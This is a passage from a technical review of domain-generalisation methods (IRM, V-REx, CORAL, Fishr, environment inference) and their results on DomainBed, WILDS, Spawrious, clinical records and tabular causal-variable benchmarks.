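| First training | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Second training | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

For each label, the raw reading x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments. The rule "predict 1 if x₁ is at least 1.5" is also right on every training example. In the test environment, it identifies only the quarter of the positive examples with c above 1.5, so its accuracy is 62.5%. The corrected reading x₁ − x₂ equals c and gives the correct label in every environment, but its distribution differs between the training environments, so the matching penalty rules it out.

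IRM and V-REx wouldn't solve this problem, because both features give perfect predictions in both training environments, so neither method would distinguish between them. Feature matching is worse because it favors the wrong feature. It does so because the water was warmer in one environment than in the other, even among samples with the same label. Mahajan and colleagues prove that matching within labels is sound if the distribution of the stable feature given the label doesn't change between environments.

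Even then it can fail in practice. In one synthetic dataset that meets this condition, a simple feature was spurious and a more complicated one was stable. ERM had a test accuracy of 57.6% on this dataset. Domain-adversarial training, MMD and CORAL scored between 53.0% and 63.1%, and their within-label versions scored between 55.9% and 64.7%. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a network learns the simple feature early and then adjusts it to satisfy the penalty.

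An alternative is to match pairs of inputs that share the same causal features, such as two photographs of the same object. This raised accuracy to 77.8%. Data augmentation produces such pairs automatically. Without it, someone has to know which inputs belong together, or an algorithm has to estimate it.

### Gradients that agree

A gradient gives the change in each weight that would alter the loss fastest. If the gradients from two environments differ, the network may be learning something specific to one of them.

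*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with arrows in one book and handwritten notes in the other. A reader could solve every puzzle by following these marks, but that wouldn't help with a new book. Suppose a model has three weights, which control its use of arrows, its use of notes and its analysis of the position. The first book might give gradients of (4, 0, 1) and the second (0, 4, 1). Their average is (2, 2, 1), so a model trained in the ordinary way mainly learns the two shortcuts.

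The AND-mask keeps a component of the average gradient only if its sign is the same in enough environments:

keep component j if |Σ sign(gₑⱼ)| ≥ τ · (number of environments),

where τ is between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, the update in the chess example becomes (0, 0, 1). The mask also suppresses noise quickly. If the signs were random, all of them would agree in half of the cases with two environments, but in only 0.2% with ten.

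However, a shortcut passes the test if its gradients point in the same direction in every environment. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label in both training environments, so the gradients from both initially push the network to use it. They begin to conflict only after the network becomes too confident for the environment with the weaker correlation. *Fishr* adds that the mask ignores the size of the gradients and can leave the network stuck at weights where too few gradient signs agree.

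Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) introduced IGA (inter-environment gradient alignment) in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* IGA penalises differences between environments' gradients in size as well as direction. The paper also proves that, under one condition, an invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case error, even in nonlinear problems. For every possible environment, there must be a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature gives. For animal photographs, the modified environment could be a studio with a green screen and the same lighting. If every animal is always photographed in its natural habitat, the condition fails, because the background is useful in every environment.

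An average gradient can hide disagreement between individual examples, so Fishr compares variances. In environment e, let vₑ hold the variance of each component of the gradient across examples, and let v be the mean of vₑ over the environments. The penalty is the average of

‖vₑ − v‖².

An example's gradient grows with its loss, so matching the variances also tends to match the losses. For the constant term of the classifier, the penalty compares mean squared errors, which makes it a version of V-REx. The variances also approximate the curvature of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the curvature differs between environments, a small change in the weights could leave one environment's loss almost unchanged and greatly increase another's. To save time, Fishr usually computes the variances only for the final classifier.

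### How strong must a penalty be?

These penalties have similar aims, but they behave differently as their strength increases. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) explains this with a method from physics. Lev Landau described phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at a critical temperature, by expanding the energy in powers of the magnetisation near zero. Wang, He and Cui expand a training objective in the same way when the network barely uses a feature.

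Their simplest model multiplies a feature by a weight w and then by a second weight θ, so its reliance on the feature is wθ. Apart from a constant, the objective is

−a·wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ)·w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ².

Here a is the signal, the average product of the feature and the label, and m is the average square of the feature. The weight decay μ penalizes large weights. The environmental sensitivity γ measures how much the feature varies across environments, and λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of a quadratic and a quartic penalty.

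When the weights are tiny, the quartic term is far smaller than the others. With w = θ = 0.1, for example, wθ is 0.01 but w²θ² is only 0.0001. The quartic penalty therefore cannot stop the weights from growing away from zero. Without it, the best θ for a given small w is aw/μ, and the objective becomes

½(μ + λ₂γ − a²/μ)·w².

If the bracket is positive, any use of the feature increases the objective. A quadratic penalty therefore removes the feature completely once λ₂ reaches

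(a²/μ − μ)/γ.

Suppose a shortcut and a stable feature both have a signal of 0.5, the weight decay is 0.1, and the sensitivity is 1 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the stable feature. Then a²/μ − μ = 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4, so the thresholds are 2.4 for the shortcut and 24 for the stable feature. Any strength between 2.4 and 24 removes the shortcut and keeps some of the stable feature. The final reliance is

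(|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ), or zero if this is negative.

The table applies this formula with m = 1, using one penalty at a time.

| Strength | Shortcut, quadratic | Stable, quadratic | Shortcut, quartic | Stable, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

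Even at the best penalty strength, removing the shortcut reduces reliance on the stable feature by a fifth. In some cases, no range of strengths removes the shortcut but keeps the stable feature. If the stable feature had a signal of only 0.15, its threshold would be 1.25, below the shortcut's 2.4, so the quadratic penalty would remove the stable feature first. The thresholds also depend on weight decay. Lowering μ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the shortcut's threshold from 2.4 to about 25.

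Wang and colleagues classify the methods by their behaviour near zero:

- Matching mean features is quadratic, because halving w halves the difference between the means and so quarters its square. IGA, CORAL with means included, and usually MMD with a kernel also have a quadratic part.
- CORAL with covariances alone is quartic, because the covariances are already proportional to w² before the penalty squares their difference. Fishr is quartic too. So is V-REx, provided that a network that ignores the feature has the same loss in every environment.
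- IRMv1 starts out quartic, but its higher-order terms can make the network's reliance on a shortcut change erratically as the penalty grows.
- Group DRO reweights the environments and may leave some reliance on the shortcut at every strength. Domain-adversarial training can be unstable.

The classification doesn't include the AND-mask. The threshold formula is exact only for the simple two-weight model, and the experiments were small. They used two-weight models, networks with one to three hidden layers of 32 units, and a network with two hidden layers of 390 units on MNIST images in which a bright marker in one corner predicted the label. The small networks broadly matched the theory's predictions.

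On MNIST, the data mattered more than whether a method removed a shortcut or shrank it. When all four environments contained the same digit images, V-REx, Fishr and matching the means all reduced the response to the marker to below 1% of its original size. Wang and colleagues measured how often the network scored a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect digit recognition would give 0.75 because the labels are noisy. With the marker reversed, ERM scored 0.22 and the other three methods scored about 0.73.

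When each environment had its own images, the network trained with V-REx kept 9% of the response to the marker and scored only 0.55 at the reported penalty strength. A strong Fishr penalty cut the response to 1%, but the network recognised digits less well and scored 0.54. A penalty strong enough to suppress the marker also reacts to small accidental differences between the images in each environment. Real environments rarely contain identical images, so this second experiment is more relevant.

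### Inferring the environments

The methods above require a record of each example's environment or group. Without one, one can try to create groups from an ordinary network's mistakes. Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel proposed this in 2021 as Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). The method trains a network with ERM, then divides the examples into the groups that make that network's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible. It then trains a new network on those groups with an invariance method.

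The IRMv1 penalty tests how the loss in each group changes when the network's outputs are scaled. Scaling them up lowers the loss on examples that the network gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong, so the penalty is largest when one group contains the correct predictions and the other contains the mistakes.

For Colored MNIST, this works very well in principle. An ERM network that predicts from colour is right on 85% of the pooled training examples. Colour matches the label in all of those examples and in none of the other 15%, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both groups. The relation between colour and label differs far more between these inferred groups than between the original environments, so any method that favours stable relations should now rely on shape.

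Faruk Ahmed and colleagues combined a similar division with a different penalty in the same year. For each label, they penalise differences between the network's average predictions in the two groups. In the Colored MNIST example, a network that uses colour would give the correct label a probability of 85% in one group and 15% in the other, whereas one that uses shape would give it 62.5% on average in both.

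But this division works only if the first network has learned the shortcut. In Kamath and colleagues' version of the task, shape is right 90% of the time and colour 77.5%, so ERM follows shape and misclassifies the examples with misleading shapes. Splitting the data by these mistakes produces one group where shape always matches the label and another where it never does. Colour matches the label 77.5% of the time in both groups, so an invariance method would choose colour. Splitting by mistakes also breaks the rule from invariant causal prediction that the division must not depend on the label.

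No algorithm could avoid this without more information. Suppose a dataset contains only a label and two unnamed bits, one of which matches the label 85% of the time and the other 75%. The first bit could be colour and the second shape, or the reverse, and the data would look the same. A method that always keeps the weaker bit is therefore right in only one of the two cases. EIIL in effect assumes that ERM learns the shortcut first.

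In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) classify graphs such as molecules. They assume that the environment mainly changes the parts of a graph that don't cause its label, and prove that the causal part then shifts least between environments. To find the causal part without environment labels, they look for the part that produces the largest internal features, because they observed that these features shrink on unfamiliar inputs. Their assumption about the environment is plausible for molecules whose properties depend on a few common chemical groups, but false in the thermometer example, where the temperature shifts between the training environments and the raw reading doesn't.

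*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order in which data were collected instead of environment labels. For instance, a robot's training data might span several months of gradually changing lighting, with no clear boundary between environments. The method trains features so that a shift detector cannot detect such changes in them.

The detector works like a gambler who bets that the data are changing. It measures how far each new example's features are from their nearest neighbour among the examples so far, and ranks this distance against those of the earlier examples. If nothing is changing, every rank is equally likely and the gambler can't expect to profit. Starting with a capital of 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%. If the features drift, the ranks become predictable and the capital can grow quickly. Training minimises

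average loss + λ · average capital of the gambler.

To deal with changes in the relation between features and label, the detector compares only examples with the same label.

In Majumdar's version of Colored MNIST, colour disagreed with the label in 10% of the first half of the training data and 40% of the second half. The method did about as well as IRM on reversed colours, although only IRM was given the point where the change occurred. It also came close to the 75% ceiling on a simpler task where the correlation changed continuously. In a simulation, a robot trained on 300 demonstrations with three combinations of table and bowl colours could place a block correctly when both colours were new.

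These tests are small, and they depend on information in the order of the data, which shuffling the examples would destroy. Majumdar also points out that the training colours varied only in their blue and green components, so the robot could still fail if the red component changed. A weak detector may miss a shift, and sometimes no useful feature has a constant distribution even though a stable prediction rule exists, as in the thermometer example. If the two training environments came one after the other, the raw reading would look constant for each label, and the detector would flag a shift in the true temperature.

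## Results on image benchmarks

Many of the tests above used data with an artificial shortcut, such as the colour of digits. Researchers have also tested the methods on large collections of ordinary images, where ERM compares much more favourably with them.

### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, more than thirty published methods claimed good results on unfamiliar environments, but their papers used different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested ERM and eight alternatives under identical conditions. Their software, DomainBed, became a standard test. It included seven datasets:

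- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which alter handwritten digits.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, in which the environments are styles of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.
- Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras in different places.

For each dataset, they hid each environment in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per hidden environment. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. For the five datasets of ordinary images, every algorithm started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and used the same crops, flips and colour changes as augmentation.

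They picked the best of the 20 settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments, on a training environment left out for the purpose, or on examples from the test environment. The table gives the average percent accuracy over all seven datasets for six of the nine algorithms.

| Method | Tuned on training environments | Tuned on a left-out environment | Tuned on the test environment |
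|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it was 11.7 points ahead. On the other six datasets it was about 1.8 points behind ERM on average.

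ERM beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and add that the older methods might improve with the same changes. Still, weak baselines probably explain some of the gains earlier papers reported.

*WILDS*, a collection by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, uses shifts that occur in practice. Its ten datasets include Camelyon17, photographs from 323 camera traps, satellite images, online comments and molecules. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarises results from when WILDS had seven datasets. Neither IRM nor CORAL improved on ERM for any of the seven, and on Camelyon17 both were more than 10 points less accurate.

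### Choosing the settings

Every invariance method has settings, such as penalty strength, that someone must choose before seeing the environment where the model will be used. On Colored MNIST, this choice determines the result. The table gives percent accuracy from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments in the environment with reversed colours.

| Method | Tuned on training environments | Tuned on a left-out environment | Tuned on the test environment |
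|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| IRM | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 37.4 |
| CORAL | 10.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MMD | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |

None of the nine algorithms scored above 10.5% when tuned on the training environments, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in those environments. A network that relies on colour therefore gets a higher validation score, and would be chosen even if one of the 20 settings produced a network that ignored colour.

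Holding out a training environment for validation doesn't help when colour predicts the label well in both training environments. It also causes trouble when one of them has reversed colours. If a network trains on ordinary colours and is validated on reversed ones, or the other way round, relying on colour gives a validation accuracy of 10% or 20%, so a network that has learned nothing and scores 50% looks better. This probably explains why most of the algorithms scored around 50% or less on the environments with ordinary colours under this rule, compared with about 73% when tuned on the training environments.

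IRM can find a network that mostly ignores colour when its settings are tuned on the test environment, as in the original experiment. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such tuning an oracle and do not consider it a valid benchmark. They argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, since any such rule needs its own assumptions about how the test data relates to the training data.

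A few examples that break the spurious correlation may not be enough to choose a good setting. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores greatly overestimated test performance. On one version of a task about blond hair, choosing by these scores also led to a worse setting than the best one available. If the validation set has only two examples from a rare group, a long search may well find a network that gets both right by luck.

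Another approach is to estimate accuracy in the new environment without labels. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that most work well on synthetic corruptions of images but generally fail on natural shifts. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, choose networks using a statistical test instead of accuracy. Their networks learn one set of features that should be stable and another that may vary between environments, and the test checks whether the two sets are independent among examples with the same label. They report that the test chose better networks than standard validation, but it depends on their causal model being right.

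### Balancing the data

In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) reached 69.7% on the reversed colours without tuning on them. Their two-stage method changes which examples the network sees.

The first stage trains a network to identify each image's environment from the image's features and label. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. An image whose colour matches its label has a 53% chance of coming from the first environment, and one whose colour doesn't match has a 33% chance. Shape matches the label equally often in both, so it doesn't help identify the environment. The network's learned features should therefore encode colour.

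The second stage pairs each image with another that has similar features but a different label, for example a red digit labelled 0 with a red digit labelled 1. Colour no longer predicts the label in these balanced data, so a network trained with ordinary ERM learns to use shape. Li and colleagues also balance the validation set in this way, so that relying on colour no longer raises a network's validation score.

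They tested the two kinds of balancing separately. The table gives accuracy on the reversed colours.

| Training method | No balancing | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 33.2 | 68.0 |

With only the validation set balanced, ERM did as well as it had when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it on the test environment, and IRM and V-REx did better than ERM. So the penalties had some benefit that didn't show up with the usual validation set. But once the training data was balanced too, no penalty improved on ERM.

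The method depends on the first stage finding only the spurious feature. If the mix of digits behind each label also differed between environments, the features would encode shape as well, and balancing would make shape less useful. The training data must also contain enough exceptions to the spurious correlation, such as cows on sand, to form pairs.

Li and colleagues also found large gains on photographs. In one task, the network had to tell whether a celebrity had a beard, and could use hats as a shortcut. When the correlation between hats and beards reversed, their method was 61.0% accurate, compared with 16.8% for ERM. However, this correlation was artificial, because the dataset simulates a biased selection of photographs. On PACS and Office-Home, where the style of the images changes, their method was slightly less accurate than ERM.

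### Varying the strength of the correlation

Zhang and colleagues tested how strong a spurious correlation must be before invariance methods help. They used records of 30,680 US intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital, training on three regions and testing on the South. They measured the chance that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

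On the original data, ERM scored 0.879, as well as a model whose training data included the South, so there was evidently no harmful shift to correct. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model an extra variable that equalled the outcome except for random errors. The error rate varied by 10 percentage points either side of an average in the training regions and was 90% in the South. An ideal model would ignore this variable and score about 0.88.

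They also tried tuning on a separate group of patients, for whom the extra variable was wrong half the time and therefore useless. The table compares ERM with the best of the seven alternatives in each case.

| Average error rate in training | ERM, tuned on training regions | Best alternative, same tuning | ERM, tuned on separate group | Best alternative, same tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
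| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The alternatives helped most when the spurious correlation was extreme, but even then they scored far below 0.88. Picking the best of seven after the test also overstates their performance. For the strongest correlation, changing the tuning data improved ERM by 0.37, about four times the best alternative's gain under the original tuning.

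The case for these methods was even weaker under other shifts. When Zhang and colleagues selected patients so that death was much more common among men in the training data and among women in the test data, no method consistently beat ERM. No method made errors more equal between men and women without reducing overall accuracy, either. On chest X-rays from four sources, with a dataset from outside the United States as the test set, CORAL scored 0.756 for pneumonia against 0.718 for ERM, but it was no better than ERM at predicting eight diagnoses at once.

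Invariance methods do better on Spawrious (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a set of 152,064 computer-generated photographs of dogs. A network must recognise four breeds against six backgrounds. In the simpler tasks, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and on a shared background in the rest. In the test, each breed appears on a background that went with another breed in training. In the harder tasks, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds in training and swap them in the test.

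The table averages accuracy over six tasks, for two sizes of network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| MMD with an autoencoder | 71.9 | 70.2 |

CORAL improved on ERM by more than 7 points with both networks, even though Lynch and colleagues tuned every method on the training environments. Tuning this way probably did less harm here than in Colored MNIST because the breed completely determines the label, so a network that uses the breed can match the validation accuracy of one that uses the background. In Colored MNIST, a network that uses the digit's shape has lower validation accuracy than one that uses its color. All the methods were 98% to 99% accurate on data like the training data.

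The comparison may exaggerate CORAL's advantage somewhat, because Lynch and colleagues used ERM's accuracy to decide which combinations of breed and background were hard. The other methods were less consistent. IRM was worse than ERM with the smaller network and slightly better with the larger one, and MMD was better than ERM only with the smaller network.

### Can these benchmarks reveal a benefit?

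Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that the environments in DomainBed, except in Colored MNIST, probably change the images without changing how images relate to labels. If so, ERM has no harmful shortcut to learn, and a method that removes shortcuts would have no advantage over ERM.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring a spurious feature only if the feature's correlation with the label reverses in the test environment or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

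A simple case shows how weak that is. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a classifier see

C = y + noise and S = νy + noise,

where both noises are independent and normal with variance 1. C is the invariant feature and S the spurious one. If ν is 1 in training, ERM uses C + S and is right 92% of the time, while a classifier that uses only C is right 84% of the time everywhere. If ν falls to 0.7 in the test environment, ERM is still right 89% of the time. The invariant classifier does better only once ν is below about 0.41. At ν = −1, ERM is no better than guessing.

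When ν stays above 0.41, the classifier that is more accurate in training is also more accurate in testing. *Accuracy on the Line* found this pattern across many networks and datasets, including the satellite and camera-trap images in WILDS. Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern is evidence of unsuitable benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. The two WILDS datasets above therefore fail the criterion. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an audit of DomainBed and WILDS found that many commonly used image datasets also fail, but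 that spurious correlations were a real concern in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million online comments.

Stanford HAI describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. These benchmarks should include this kind of shift, for example by testing on patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet.

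Even a dataset that shows the usual pattern overall may contain groups of images on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the test set. A search like this is bound to find some groups, but their size suggests that averages can hide a common problem.

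The pattern also depends on label noise and on when training stops. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added label noise to satellite images with a spurious correlation. Among networks that memorised the noisy labels, higher accuracy on the training distribution no longer went with higher OOD accuracy. The pattern held when the labels were clean or when training stopped before memorisation.

This criticism explains why a useful method could show no gain on PACS or Office-Home, but not the results on Colored MNIST or on Zhang and colleagues' altered patient records. In those tests the correlation did reverse, and the invariance penalties still did badly unless the tuning data revealed the problem.

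### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, offer a different explanation, which concerns the methods themselves. They define success as finding a predictor that is the best possible one in every environment. They assume that the causal features, such as the shape of an animal, take all their possible values somewhere in the training data, and that any image contains enough information about these features to predict the label. Two conditions are then necessary:

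- The predictor must be optimal in every training environment.
- The representation must keep all the information in the image about the causal features.

A predictor that is optimal in every training environment is sure to succeed if any one of three conditions also holds: its representation depends only on the causal features, the training environments cover every combination of causal and spurious features, or the predictor remains optimal under every transformation that preserves the causal features. Feature matching, IRM and data augmentation each rely on one of these conditions. But a few training environments are not enough to check whether any of them holds.

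Vuong and colleagues argue that penalties aimed at these conditions can violate the necessary conditions. In the thermometer example above, for instance, matching the features ruled out the correct temperature. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports a similar problem in trained networks. Many algorithms made features invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. When invariance increased in new environments, the features sometimes became less useful for predicting the label.

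The theory also gives a reason why ensembles do well. An ensemble combines several networks, or averages one network's weights from different points in training. Different networks may pick up different causal features, so the combination is less likely to miss one. Vuong and colleagues note that SWAD, a weight-averaging method, beats ERM by a large margin on the standard benchmarks even though it has no invariance penalty. Their own method, which matches features only within separate subspaces to avoid losing information, improved results in all their experiments.

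However, the definition of success excludes the original Colored MNIST. In that dataset, colour improves predictions even when the shape is known, by an amount that differs between environments, so no single predictor is optimal in all of them. The definition fits most photographs better, because the animal usually determines the label and the background adds no further information.

### The effect of pretraining

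Recent methods start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web images, and benchmark scores have risen sharply. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that it is unclear whether the gains come from better methods for training on several environments or from stronger pretraining.

Li and colleagues' 2022 experiments help separate the two. They took CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and EVA, an image network with a billion parameters, and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the test environments.

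| Network and training | Colored MNIST | Beards and hats | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 51.5 | 52.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50, balanced data | 71.2 | 66.1 | 84.8 | 65.7 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 64.1 | 48.3 |
| CLIP, large transformer | 52.5 | 53.8 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| EVA | 51.3 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 90.7 |

EVA gained 13 points over ERM on PACS and 24 on Office-Home. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, CORAL gained 0.3 and 1.1 points on the same datasets. So for changes of style, nearly all of the improvement comes from larger pretrained networks. Pretraining data alone is not enough, since CLIP with a ResNet-50 did much worse than ERM, though ERM could adjust the whole network while CLIP trained only a final classifier.

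With reversed correlations, by contrast, CLIP and EVA gained at most 4 points, while balancing the data gained 20 on Colored MNIST and 14 on the photographs. A pretrained network may represent both the beard and the hat very well, but an ordinary classifier trained on those features will still use the hat if the hat predicts the label. Li and colleagues did not combine CLIP or EVA with an invariance penalty, so their results don't show whether a penalty would make such networks rely less on the hat.

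The gains on PACS and Office-Home may also be weak evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar environments. Web images include many sketches and cartoons, so a style missing from the training environments may be common in the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for not addressing the information that pretrained weights can leak about the supposedly unseen test environment.

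## Results on tabular data with variables labelled as causal

Tabular data makes it easier to test whether causal features transfer better to new environments. The columns are variables such as age and occupation, and researchers have often studied which of them affect the outcome. One can therefore train one model on the likely causes and another on every column, then compare them in a new environment. Image benchmarks cannot test this directly, because nobody can list the pixels that cause a label.

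Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Fourteen came from TableShift, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt's 2023 benchmark of distribution shift in tabular data. Most of the data describe people in the United States, and the tasks range from predicting unemployment to predicting death in hospital. In each task, models are trained on data from one or more environments and tested on data from a different one.

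### Labelling the variables

Nastl and Hardt called a variable causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. They called a variable anti-causal if the reverse is true. The arguably causal variables include all the causal ones, variables that affect the outcome but may be affected by it, and variables that plausibly affect it. Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables using published research, information from government bodies and the advice of a medical practitioner.

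In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups and the table has 25 variables:

- Four are causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking.
- Seventeen are arguably causal. Besides those four, they include obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking. A diagnosis of diabetes can lead people to change these habits, so the causation may run both ways.
- Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and health insurance. Nastl and Hardt put insurance here because the cost of treating diabetes gives people a reason to buy it.

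The strict list is conservative but omits obesity, one of the best-known risk factors. The table shows how much the lists shrink in this task and six others.

| Outcome | Test environment | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
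| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Correct answer in an online learning tool | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | none |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of variables, Nastl and Hardt trained plain neural networks, networks designed for tables, boosted trees (in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), and robust methods such as Group DRO. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results required training about 42,000 models. To compare the sets, they reported the methods with the highest test accuracy on each, which makes the results for every set slightly optimistic.

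### Causal variables against all variables

In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test environments, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal variables always did at least as well as those that used only the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. This isn't very surprising for a task such as predicting income, where the strictly causal variables are age, sex, race and place of birth, and education and occupation are left out.

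A less accurate model could still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy fell between the training and test environments. In seven tasks, it fell significantly less with all the variables than with the causal ones. It fell less with the causal variables only in the task of predicting death in hospital, where the models predicted the more common label. The drops with all the variables and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

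The drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of stability, though. A model that gives everyone the same label becomes less accurate whenever that label becomes rarer, even if no relation between the variables has changed.

Adding anti-causal variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in the test environment in all five tasks that had them, although they might be expected to do the most harm. Used alone, the anti-causal variables predicted no better than a constant label in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the test environment.

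Some of the labels are probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt checked how much this matters. They removed causal variables one at a time, added other variables to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the variables in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of variables. The exception was in the online learning tool task, where accuracy at new schools improved without the variable that records which skill a question tests. This variable is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors. The variable may have lowered accuracy because the mix of skills differed greatly between the training and test schools.

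Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal variables one at a time to find the useful ones. In the task on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, knowing which hospital the patient was in helped. In the voting task, knowing people's opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control helped. Nastl and Hardt suggest that hospitals serve populations with different risks, and that opinions may indicate membership of groups with different attitudes to civic duty.

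### Invariance methods and causal discovery

Methods such as IRM and V-REx need at least two training environments with enough data, and only eight of the 16 tasks had them. On these eight, Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, V-REx, the AND-mask, IB-IRM (IRM with an information bottleneck) and a causal method that matches feature distributions. None ever beat standard models trained on the arguably causal variables. They usually scored between those models and standard models trained on the strictly causal variables. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have extracted something like the causal variables from the table, or may simply have predicted poorly.

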